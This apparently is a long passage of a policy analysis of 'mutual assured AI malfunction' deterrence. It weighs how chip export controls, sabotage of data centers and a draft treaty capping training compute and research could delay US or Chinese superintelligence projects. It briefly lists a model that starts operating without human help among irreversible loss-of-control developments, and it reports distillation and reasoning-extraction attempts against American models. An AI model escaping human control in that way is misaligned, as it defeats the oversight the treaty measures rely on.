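According to Sanderson and colleagues, DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, never money. After the new rule, Tencent president Martin Lau told investors that a future Hunyuan model could take longer to develop with reduced access to compute, and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for building data centers. Executives have an interest in blaming delays on Washington, but they also have reasons not to alarm investors, and their companies' actions are consistent with a real shortage.

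Since mid-November, DeepSeek has limited the length of documents that its chatbot will read, to free chips for training. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, suspended new subscriptions soon after releasing its Kimi K3 model in July. A state that lost its clusters would face a larger version of the same choice between training its next model and running its current one. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba also told reporters that research has repeatedly slowed in the past year, partly because of a lack of compute. There is little other direct evidence that a shortage of chips slows AI research as well as training, and nobody has published how large the effect was.

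Most of the expected delays are months long. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but one source expects the new rule to delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign compute.

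The immediate loss looks smaller for the country as a whole. If effective compute kept growing 15× a year, losing the quarter of its compute that it rents would set China back 1.3 months. Losing the smuggled fifth as well would raise the setback to 2.6 months. Some developers would be set back much more than this average because they rely more heavily on foreign data centers.

The calculation also leaves out lost growth. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress projected that the foreign compute available to Chinese companies would grow from about one million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If China can't replace that growth, its lag will increase each year, as in the second table. Chinese chipmakers can't yet supply the missing compute. SMIC is running at 98 percent of capacity, and The Straits Times reports that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than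 a year for the latest domestic chips.

Companies that only use AI have hardly noticed the controls. The founder of a Chinese education company told AFP that very few developers of AI applications train their own models, and that those who do don't need the best chips (*US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, The Straits Times). A lack of advanced chips hinders building the next leading model far more than using the models China already has.

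### Learning from American models

Distillation could explain another part of the short lag. Lin reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorized distillation of its models by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked some of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot had earlier said that Kimi K3's gains came from changes in the model's design, not from distillation. Both American companies compete with the developers they accuse, and neither they nor Moonshot have shown how much of K3's ability came from American models.

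A developer that learns from a stronger model can stay close behind it with little compute, so a short lag doesn't prove that the developer's own methods are efficient. DeepSeek's V3 is better evidence of efficient Chinese methods than China's overall lag is, because DeepSeek disclosed the compute it used and described its methods, which other developers can test. But V3 also built on much foreign research.

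Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects measures against distillation to take effect sooner than limits on compute. Distillation mainly helps with post-training, so losing it would slow updates to existing models. Losing rented chips would mostly delay the long pre-training runs behind new flagship models. American companies tightened access to their models at about the same time as Washington restricted chip rentals, so if Chinese developers fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay comes from each measure.

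### What a complete cutoff would change

Chinese developers had several ways around the controls, and a wartime attacker would affect them differently.

| Source of compute or methods | After strikes on data centers in China | After a complete embargo |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiled and smuggled chips | Lost where the attacker finds them | Kept, but no new ones arrive |
| Chips rented abroad | Kept, unless the host countries cut off access | Lost |
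| Domestic chip production | Continues, unless the attacker hits factories | Continues, limited by a lack of foreign machines |
| American models behind a paid service | Lost if the companies refuse access | Lost |
| Published methods and downloaded models | Kept if copies survive | Kept |

Neither method alone removes everything, but together they would leave China mainly with hidden chips, domestic production and knowledge. China's experience since 2022 is a poor guide to how an AI project would do after both, because the export controls have slowed China while it still had millions of chips. A full cutoff would delay it longer.

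The controls also gave their targets time to prepare. Chinese companies had about a year to stockpile H800s, and according to Lin, some foreign data centers already serving Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027 to obtain permission to continue. A surprise attack would give no warning, but a threat can only deter a rival that knows about it, and a rival that takes the threat seriously has good reason to stockpile chips and spread them out.

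China's shortages also occur in a market where many companies compete for chips. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100 equivalents would fill 28 clusters of 100,000 chips, or 21 if a quarter of the chips are abroad. A government that prioritized one project could give it ample compute for training even while DeepSeek was rationing its chatbot. Export controls this loose can't stop a determined great power from training a model on a cluster of that size, though they could still limit how many copies of the finished model it runs.

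Chip export controls provide the least evidence about a race to a new and dangerous capability, because Chinese developers have mostly been catching up with capabilities that American companies had already shown. Falling compute requirements help most with this kind of catching up. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors in compute to reach new dangerous capabilities first, and nothing in the record since 2022 contradicts this. The controls may therefore be fairly good at keeping China from reaching a capability first, but much worse at keeping China from ever reaching it.

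Export controls may also become less effective as the rival makes more of its own chips. Hindustan Times cites a UBS forecast that domestic companies could make nearly 90 percent of the AI processors China uses in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. The share also rises when imports fall, so a larger share doesn't necessarily mean plenty of chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect China to make only 1 to 2 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2026, measured by computing power. But if domestic production grows large enough to supply a dangerous project, refusing to sell chips will no longer stop it. The United States would then have to cut off the machines and parts that Chinese chip factories need, or be ready to attack the factories.

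## Is a delay enough to deter?

A delay can make a state lose the AI race if it is longer than that state's lead over its rivals. Chinese developers are about six months behind American ones, so a strike that set the American leader back nine months could make it lose the race. The same strike would do far less to a leader two years ahead. As compute requirements fall, the same attack causes a shorter delay and can erase only a smaller lead, which weakens the threat.

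### Why a delay may not be enough

David Abecassis makes the basic objection in MIRI's essay on MAIM. A state that wins a race to superintelligence could gain permanent dominance, and one that stays out could end up under a rival's control. Sabotage probably can't guarantee that a project fails, so the threat is mostly that the state would get the same prize later.

A state goes ahead when *pV*, its chance of success times the value of the prize, exceeds *c*, its expected losses from trying. If *c* is 20, a threat must lower the chance of success below 20 percent to deter the state when *V* is 100, and below 2 percent when *V* is 1,000. A strike that leaves the state likely to succeed a year later keeps its chance of success above both thresholds.

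Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organization, points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) that a low chance of success deters an attack on an AI project only if the attempt is expensive. The same is true of a state building AI. As compute requirements fall, another attempt at the same model costs less, so the state has less to lose by trying again after a strike.

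Abecassis allows that leaders may be more cautious than an expected-value calculation suggests. A high chance of losing an enormous investment, or of starting a war, might deter a government even if the expected value of going ahead were positive. But fear of a rival can also make leaders reckless. And where private companies build the AI, a government may let them race because it fears spoiling its own chance of winning.

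His experience of war games gives the objection some support. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development. He admits that the sample is small. The results also depend on what the games' designers assume about sabotage.

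Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that an attacker could count on causing the delay. Nuclear retaliation deters because it would almost certainly succeed, but a cyberattack might not stop an AI project, and developers can replace data centers or move a training run to another site. The attacker also has to expect a response. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders could prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Missiles would be even more dangerous, because China apparently can't launch a long-range missile strike that the United States would know to be non-nuclear, as Delaney notes in a later review for IAPS.

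In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question what a threatened state would gain by giving in. In a passage that AI Frontiers quotes, they argue that halting is essentially as bad for the state as being attacked, since it loses its program either way. But a state that races might finish before the attack. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state which finished in time could then prevent the attack.

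Holding back would harm a state as much as a strike only if the state had to give up advanced AI completely. MAIM's supporters want to tie the threat to especially dangerous activities, such as fully automated AI research. A state that gave up only those activities would keep its clusters, its customers and perhaps its lead, all of which it could lose in a strike. Still, racing and accepting the damage becomes more attractive as the delay caused by a strike gets shorter.

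### How supporters of MAIM reply

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered the critics in AI Frontiers in September 2025. They set a lower standard for MAIM than the critics do, arguing that it needs to hold off dangerous projects only "for some years".

Hendrycks and Khoja also think MAIM would be useful against a state determined to race. Other states could respond to its project with increasingly serious sabotage, and each step would show how strongly they object and how far they might go. The racing state would have to spend money and effort on protecting its project even before anyone attacked it, leaving less for research. If it continued anyway and refused to negotiate, the others could be more confident that it wanted dominance, and could consider stronger measures. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state expecting this response would pursue dominance whatever the consequences.

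They expect the threat to lead to negotiation because states would prefer having some view of, and power over, each other's projects to an all-out race. A wary government is unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless it can detect cheating and respond to it. Sabotage would give it a way to respond from the start, and inspections could later give it a way to detect cheating.

This reply answers part of the objection, since the threat also makes racing more expensive. But a delay of "some years" is hard to achieve. In the simulations described earlier, only extensive attacks on compute delayed superintelligence for years, and no attack in the final year delayed it by more than three years. The cyberattacks and covert sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja would start with might delay it by only months. The cost of protection, which they expect to slow a racing state, would also shrink as compute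 requirements fall, because a state can bury or hide 1,000 chips much more easily than 100,000.

Whether a shorter delay could still bring a leader to negotiate depends on how close its competitors are.

### Comparing the setback with the lead

Let *L* be the leader's lead over the attacker, *S* the setback that the attack causes, and *R* any setback that the attacker's own project suffers in return, all in months. After both sides have struck, the leader's remaining lead is

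*L* + *R* − *S*

The attack removes the leader's chance of being first if *S* is greater than *L* + *R*.

| Case | Lead before the attack | Setback to the leader | Setback to the attacker | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close race | 6 months | 9 months | None | The attacker finishes 3 months ahead |
| Long lead | 24 months | 9 months | None | The leader finishes 15 months ahead |
| Close race, with retaliation | 6 months | 9 months | 9 months | The leader finishes 6 months ahead |

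In the close race, a leader that expects the attack and has no effective response would do better to negotiate. A leader with a two-year lead can suffer the attack and still win comfortably. Retaliation that does equal damage restores the original lead, and setting the attacker back by even three months would produce a tie. A leader that can retaliate equally therefore has little reason to fear losing the race, though it may still fear the war.

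At 6× a year, losing nine-tenths of its chips would set the leader back about 14 months without new deliveries but only 4.5 months with them. Given these setbacks, calculated earlier, a leader with a six-month head start would stay narrowly ahead after a strike on the cluster alone but fall well behind if its supply of new chips were also cut off.

The attacker's own project may slow down even without retaliation, because a follower that copies the leader has less to copy when the leader stops advancing. A nine-month setback to the American leader might therefore not give a Chinese project that was six months behind a three-month lead. The leader could also attack first to protect its position. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash) covers wars that states might start to secure the advantages of advanced AI or to deny them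 to a rival.

Reaching superintelligence first may not be enough to secure dominance. Delaney points out in the IAPS review that reaching it a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme, because supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities. Suppose a leader needs a six-month lead to become dominant. If it starts 12 months ahead and a strike sets it back nine, it finishes first by three months but still fails to dominate. The attacker then needs a shorter setback than the simple condition requires. But a commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article warns that when progress accelerates, a short lead in time can mean a large lead in capability. Three months might then be enough for dominance.

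A state with no serious AI project can't win by delaying the leader once. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it can't otherwise compete. But if Russia set the American leader back nine months, China would benefit most. To protect itself by delay alone, Russia would have to repeatedly attack every project that came close. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest in AI Frontiers that countries like Russia might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals or stealing their best models.

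Repeated attacks could wear down a long lead. Three setbacks of nine months each would more than cancel a 24-month lead. If better methods and protection made each setback a third shorter than the one before, cancelling the lead would take six. A single attack could set AI back that far only at a much higher risk. Delaney cites the view that a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage the power grid and electronics badly enough to set AI back by years, but the United States would regard that as a nuclear attack.

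An attacker that wants negotiation has to make its own restraint conditional on the leader's. If it promised never to build superintelligence, the leader would have less to fear from a delay, since nobody would overtake it. Delaney expects that the United States would probably escalate if the attacker kept racing while it sabotaged the leader. The most persuasive offer is therefore to stop if the leader stops, and otherwise to attack and race.

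### How likely is the threat to work?

Delaney's December 2025 review for IAPS puts rough probabilities on the MAIM argument. He assumes that the United States leads and China is the attacker, and divides the argument into three claims, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
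2. China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 25 percent, which Delaney describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. But by his definitions, the first two claims already include a six-month delay, and the chance that both are true is 42 percent. The 25 percent is the chance that China causes the delay and the United States then backs down. The remaining 17 percent is the chance that China causes the delay but the United States keeps going.

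Neither figure is exactly the probability that deterrence works. If a threat alone made the United States hold back, China would never need to attack, and the second claim, as Delaney defines it, would be false even though deterrence had worked. He acknowledges this possibility, noting that if Washington thought an attack was likely and expected to give way, its best strategy might be not to race visibly. The percentages are one researcher's judgments, useful mainly for showing where the argument could fail.

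The first claim depends partly on how large the prize is. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI will not let a state conquer a rival with well-protected nuclear weapons. If both governments believed him, *V* would be much smaller and a modest delay might be enough to deter, but China would also have less reason to threaten an attack. Mueller argues in the same collection that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more here than the truth. Delaney notes that influential people in China tend to be more skeptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence.

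Recent events have weakened one reason for doubting the second claim. Wildeford and Delaney wrote that governments saw missile attacks on data centers as unacceptable. Iran has since attacked data centers in the Gulf, which CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes as "a sea change in warfare". The article also reports that a March 11 strike hit a data center in Tehran linked to an Iranian bank. But Iran was not trying to stop an AI project, and it did not attack a data center in a nuclear-armed country.

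The third claim is about domestic politics as much as strategy. Delaney thinks the American public cares little about achieving dominance through AI and would care a great deal about avoiding nuclear war. A president might still find it hard to give way under attack, because opponents could call it submission. Delaney suggests the government could avoid that accusation by saying it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns.

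### Why a shrinking setback encourages an early attack

A threat can weaken while it is still working. Suppose a state planned a 90-day run on 100,000 chips and gave it up for fear of attack. It keeps its chips, and its researchers go on improving their methods. The compute needed for the run therefore falls every month, and destroying the same nine-tenths of the cluster causes less delay. The table applies the earlier setback formula to attacks at different dates, assuming that the cluster does not grow and no new chips arrive after the attack.

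| When the attacker strikes | Setback if requirements fall 3× a year | Setback if they fall 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 19 months | 14 months |
| In 6 months | 14 months | 9.5 months |
| In 1 year | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| In 18 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| In 2 years | 3 months | 3 weeks |

If compute requirements fall 6× a year, the attack would cancel a six-month lead only if it came within the first 10 months. At 3× a year, it would have to come within about 16 months. If the state added chips while it waited, it would have even less to fear from losing nine-tenths of them.

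As time passes, an attacker learns more about whether a project is dangerous, but a strike becomes less effective. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a project is dangerous and expects to know for certain in a year. If compute requirements fall 6× a year, a strike today would cancel a six-month lead, but by the attacker's own estimate there is a 90 percent chance that the project isn't dangerous. If the attacker waits a year, it would strike only a dangerous project, but the strike would no longer cancel the lead.

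This pressure is strongest once the state has enough compute to train the dangerous model. The simulations showed that years before that point, destroying data centers achieves little and attacking chip production works better. The most effective campaign against a project several years from its goal would therefore start with chip factories, long before anyone could show the project was dangerous.

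The AI Frontiers commentary on MAIM's observability problem suggests that evidence about a rival's progress may remain poor until very late. Automated AI research would be a clearer sign of danger, but Abecassis warns in the MIRI essay that waiting for it leaves almost no margin for error. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which they consider long enough to disrupt the research. An attacker with several months' warning could act, but the attack might gain little if the surviving chips were by then enough to continue.

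Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other so closely, and with so much room for error, that the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." He also thinks superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would force a government to choose between attacking and accepting defeat. He says most reports suggest Chinese experts see no such moment approaching. This would make an early attack less tempting, though Mazarr accepts that governments might act on a belief in sudden dominance even if it was wrong.

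Falling compute requirements also give the follower an alternative to attacking. If it can match the leader's models within months, it may never fall far enough behind to be in danger. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach advanced AI first, then steal what it could and concentrate on using the technology better. Delaney objects that China's shortage of compute could leave it behind even with the same models, since it couldn't run as many copies. For any fixed task, that objection weakens as the compute needed to run models falls.

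### What nuclear programs show

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Like an AI project under threat, Iran's program relied on large, visible sites full of specialized machines. These machines, called centrifuges, enrich uranium for reactors or bombs.

Sabotage has caused only modest delays. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, destroyed Iranian centrifuges, but according to MIRI it probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. A cyberattack that ruined the same share of an AI cluster would lengthen a 90-day training run by 11 days.

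Bombing did more damage, but officials disagreed about how much time it gained. After Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, a leaked preliminary assessment by American military intelligence put the delay at a few months. The Pentagon's spokesman soon put it at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. If estimates varied this much in an AI race, an attacker would not know whether it had erased a rival's six-month lead.

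Better technology also reduced how many machines Iran needed to keep. Its newer centrifuges enrich uranium several times as fast as its first ones, so a smaller and more easily hidden plant can do the same work. These centrifuges and a growing stock of partly enriched uranium cut the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb. American officials estimated that time at about a year under the 2015 nuclear agreement and one or two weeks in 2024. The uranium stock resembles a saved copy of a partly trained AI model, since a state that still has either after an attack does not have to start again.

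But an AI project is harder to delay than a nuclear one in two respects. Iran had to manufacture and install each new centrifuge, just as better chips have to be made and installed, but a developer can use a new training method on chips it already owns. The compute needed for a given AI capability also keeps falling, while the amount of enrichment needed for a bomb's worth of material stays the same.

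In another respect, a delay may deter an AI program more easily than a nuclear one, because a country seeking dominance through AI gains much less if a rival achieves it first. Nuclear weapons can still deter an invasion even if a country gets them ten years late. Iran was not racing a rival for an advantage that only one state could hold, so its experience is weak evidence on whether a nine-month setback would deter an AI leader with a competitor six months behind.

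Iran had not built a bomb by June 2025, though it had been able to enrich uranium for many years. Sabotage, sanctions, negotiations and Iran's own choices may all have contributed, and nobody can say how much of the delay came from attacks. The United States began another campaign of strikes on Iran in February 2026, about eight months after the first. It could strike again because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A state trying to delay American or Chinese AI by repeated bombing would be attacking a nuclear power each time.

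## Can states keep compute denial effective as requirements fall?

States could tighten their limits on hardware as compute requirements fall, or try to slow the fall by restricting research into more efficient AI. Limits that kept pace would reach ordinary computers in about nine years if requirements fall 3× a year, or three and a half years if they fall 16× a year. Research is much harder to check than a data center. The understandings that the United States and China announced in late 2026 include neither measure.

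### Acting before the rival has its chips

In MIRI's essay on MAIM, David Abecassis suggests moving the red line earlier, from automated AI research to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. A foreign government can watch chip factories and large data centers, but it can hardly tell how close a rival's model is to automating research. An early attack would also leave less hardware available when better methods arrive. In the simulations, attacks on chip factories worked best when superintelligence was still years away.

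The main objection is that an earlier line would delay other benefits of AI, as Abecassis acknowledges. Companies, hospitals and universities use the same chips, so the rival would have to give up much of its AI industry to remove a danger that may be years off. The United States and China are also already past any strict line, so the threat would have to make them close sites they have paid for. Abecassis asks why states do not already use threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, to stop AI progress. If the reason is that no government is frightened enough yet, governments may never start a plan that has to begin before the danger is visible.

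A state would also have to keep lowering a red line based on the number of chips. If it threatens to attack any cluster of more than 100,000 chips and requirements fall 6× a year, a cluster of about 17,000 can do the same training a year later. A red line on chip production would need less adjustment, but the rival would keep its existing chips, which better methods make more useful every year.

### Lowering the limit on training

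*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and caps further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, while smaller runs would need no approval.

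The upper limit is a third of what DeepSeek used for V3 and 1/300 of the run in the 100,000-chip example. Scher and colleagues set it low partly to leave room for algorithmic progress. If the most efficient way to train a dangerous model takes *D* FLOP today and the limit stays at *L*, developers can train that model legally after

ln(*D*/*L*)/ln(*a*) years,

where *a* is again the yearly fall in requirements. If the example run is the smallest dangerous one, the limit holds for 5.2 years at 3× a year and for 2.1 years at 16×.

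To keep the original margin, states have to lower the limit as fast as requirements fall. After three years, it would be about 4 × 10²² FLOP at the slower rate and 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP at the faster one. The table shows when the limit would fall below the compute used in some training runs that hardly anyone considers dangerous today.

| Training run | Approximate FLOP | Illegal after, at 3× a year | Illegal after, at 16× a year |
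|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B, trained by volunteers over the internet | 5 × 10²³ | 8 months | 3 months |
| 90 days on 16 H100s | 5 × 10²² | 2.7 years | 13 months |
| A typical notable model of 2023 | 1.3 × 10²² | 4 years | 19 months |
| One month on a consumer computer | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 9 years | 3.5 years |

The last row assumes a machine as fast as those in the *Agora* experiment. Nanochat, the hobby project that matches GPT-2 for $73, probably takes about as much compute.

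The draft allows anyone to connect up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Once a cluster of that size can exceed the training limit in a few months, governments also have to lower the cluster limit. To keep pace with requirements, they would have to cut it from 16 chips to one in 2.5 years if requirements fall 3× a year, or in one year if they fall 16×. Governments would then need to inspect university laboratories and small companies. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

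The draft allows exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. The exemptions would reduce the burden on industry, but inspectors would have to confirm that each exempt project was what its owner claimed.

Politics could delay cuts to the treaty's compute limit. The head of the treaty's technical body may lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. To keep pace, the limit would have to fall by about 9 percent a month if compute requirements fall 3× a year, and by about 21 percent a month if they fall 16× a year. The two governments would have to agree on these cuts while researchers still disagree about how fast requirements are falling, and a government secretly preparing to break the treaty could veto them.

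### Restricting research that saves compute

The draft treaty also restricts research, because a limit would not have to fall so quickly if methods improved more slowly. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. Another such discovery could make a limit unsafe with little warning, and an approach to AI outside deep learning might need far less compute from the start.

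The draft covers research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, distributed training, more efficient AI chips, and chip manufacturing. A division of the technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under government monitoring. Member states could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capabilities. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list.

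Such limits would be useful even if they only slowed progress. With a 300-fold margin, slowing the fall in requirements from 3× to 1.5× a year would make a fixed limit last 14 years instead of five. They would do less to lengthen the delay caused by a strike. If a state lost nine-tenths of its chips and could not replace them, it would be set back 14 months with progress at 6× a year, and 27 months even if progress stopped.

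Verification would focus on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only a few hundred people may be critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Monitoring everyone who could contribute would be far harder, since about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

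Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret program, but they acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could escape attention. This gap is serious because about half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier study would have been possible on eight H100s. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett adds that governments may refuse to let foreigners inspect classified research, so a state with no secret program might be unable to prove that it has none. And if AI systems can do the research themselves, interviewing human researchers will reveal much less.

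### Would research limits do more harm than good?

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea," and they accept that their treaty would give up useful AI capabilities, end the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information, and create powers that governments could abuse. Smaller companies and poorer countries would lose the most if efficiency stopped improving, because cheaper training lets them build models that only rich developers could previously afford.

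A ban on teaching and publishing would also face legal trouble. Under American law, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works privately. Scher and colleagues use this rule as a precedent but note that its constitutionality remains unsettled, because the government dropped a 1979 case that might have tested it. Officials would also find it much harder to decide what to restrict in AI, because a better training method can improve medical software as well as a dangerous model, while nuclear weapon designs have few civilian uses.

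Skeptics can also point out that similar controls have not stopped every state. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb. Most people would still call that treaty a success, but by the standard Scher and colleagues set for their own treaty, a single superintelligence built anywhere would be a failure. Research limits could even make secret programs more valuable, since a state that continued its research while others stopped would pull ahead, and outsiders would know less about how little compute it needed.

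Scher and colleagues answer the charge that the treaty would help authoritarian governments by arguing that the present race is more dangerous, because it could give one to ten people control of superintelligence. This argument will persuade only people who think superintelligence is fairly close. Anyone who doubts this will see the treaty as a definite loss of useful research in exchange for protection against a speculative danger.

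The limits could still support compute denial without stopping every secret laboratory. Governments can restrict publication and funding much more easily than private thought, and a country that has lost its clusters relies heavily on foreign papers and downloadable models. If the leading AI countries published less, that country would recover more slowly, even if its own researchers ignored the limits. The leading countries would also lose the benefit of each other's work.

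### Agreeing to keep compute exposed

States could agree not to take advantage of the trend toward smaller, scattered clusters. A reader defending MAIM suggests this in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, arguing that states which prefer the stability of mutual vulnerability might keep their compute centralized even when AI no longer requires it. They could also disclose how much compute they have, where it is and what it is doing, and leave it without hardened defenses.

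States have agreed to stay vulnerable before. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet defenses against each other's missiles until the United States withdrew 30 years later.

To centralize compute, the draft treaty would require each state to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s into declared facilities within 120 days and to update its list of them at least every 90 days. Inspectors might need to be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Scher and colleagues argue that concentrated chips are easier to watch and disable, and that deterrence by denial is stronger when a state has good reason to expect that its chips would be disabled. If a state keeps almost all its chips in known places, an attacker might destroy 99 percent of them instead of 90. That would roughly double the setback if compute requirements fell 6×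 a year and no new chips arrived.

Governments would have to leave some of their most valuable assets open to attack by outsiders as well as by the other parties to the agreement. The UAE, by contrast, began considering whether to spread out its planned campus after Iran's strikes in the Gulf. A state that expects to win the race has even less reason to cooperate. Wildeford and Delaney write that it could instead harden its sites, conceal its progress, and threaten massive retaliation for any attack.

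Centralization also loses value if some chips stay hidden. If compute requirements fall 6× a year, 1,000 undeclared chips could do the example run after 2.6 years, even if the state had declared all the others. The agreement would therefore need limits on research, or steadily better searches for hidden chips, to keep working.

According to the commenter, some of these conditions don't need an agreement. A state could threaten to attack any large underground data center that a rival started to build. Construction on that scale is hard to hide. However, the threat would do little against a rival that put its chips in ordinary commercial buildings.

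### Threatening more than compute

If denial becomes too weak, a state can threaten other AI projects, or targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis thinks such threats might help a state obtain inspections. MAIM's supporters expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspectors, but he points out that this is circular, because the attacker needs inspections to know when a rival has crossed the red line and can't credibly threaten to respond to a crossing it can't see. A threat against other assets would not depend on knowing what was happening inside the project.

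This changes denial into punishment, which deters only if the threatened harm exceeds the value of the prize multiplied by the chance of success. The attacker therefore has to threaten more harm as denial weakens. Suppose the prize is worth 1,000. If a strike would leave the project a 20 percent chance of success, threatening harm of more than 200 is enough to deter the state. If better methods raise that chance to 80 percent, the harm has to exceed 800.

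Larger threats are more dangerous and often harder to believe. Abecassis says that using broader attacks to obtain inspections appears to be unprecedented, and he notes that states have reason to resist this kind of blackmail. A nuclear-armed rival could also respond with equally broad threats.

### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided they had to. He assumes a system much like the draft treaty and looks for developments that would make it costly or impossible. He identifies 15, sorts them into four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

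| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | None | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | Chip owners defeat monitoring |
| Limits on training | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI or gains from running models for longer | Distributed training; failure of research limits | None |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains one; a model becomes public; a model starts operating without human help | None | None |
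| Politics | None | Society depends on AI or strongly supports it; power shifts among states | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |

Many of these problems make others worse. If research limits fail, methods for distributed training can advance and compute requirements can keep falling. Lower requirements make distributed training more useful to a secret project and can lead directly to a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments have to control the much smaller clusters that can run it. Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

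Algorithmic progress is hard to reverse because a method is knowledge. A government can confiscate chips or close a factory, but it can't make researchers around the world forget a technique or prove that nobody has kept the code. Governments could still slow future discoveries by limiting research, though earlier gains would remain. Barnett believes they would need some limits of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months.

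He recommends five steps that governments could take now:

- Find existing AI chips, crack down on smuggling, and require new chips to report their location. Small buyers should mostly rent chips through cloud companies instead of owning them.
- Keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places by controlling exports of manufacturing equipment.
- Develop reliable ways to tell what monitored chips are doing, including whether they are training a model or only running one.
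- Require AI developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and protect employees who expose violations.
- Build trust between the United States and China, for example by exchanging the locations of major data centers.

These measures are far cheaper than a halt, and several would also help with ordinary export controls. But none restricts research today, so compute requirements would keep falling while governments prepared. The measures would mainly make a later agreement easier to enforce. Exchanging data center locations would also give each side a better list of targets, which would help deterrence by denial but may be one reason for governments to refuse.

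Barnett argues for acting early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. That uncertainty is real, but it doesn't determine how much a government should give up to keep its options open. It is a stronger reason for measures that sacrifice little, such as tracking chips, than for an immediate ban on efficiency research.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Berkowitz (2026) reported in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the U.S. and Chinese governments would begin regular talks on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". Before the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and set up a direct channel for reporting serious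 incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The aims he described did not include limits on compute or research.

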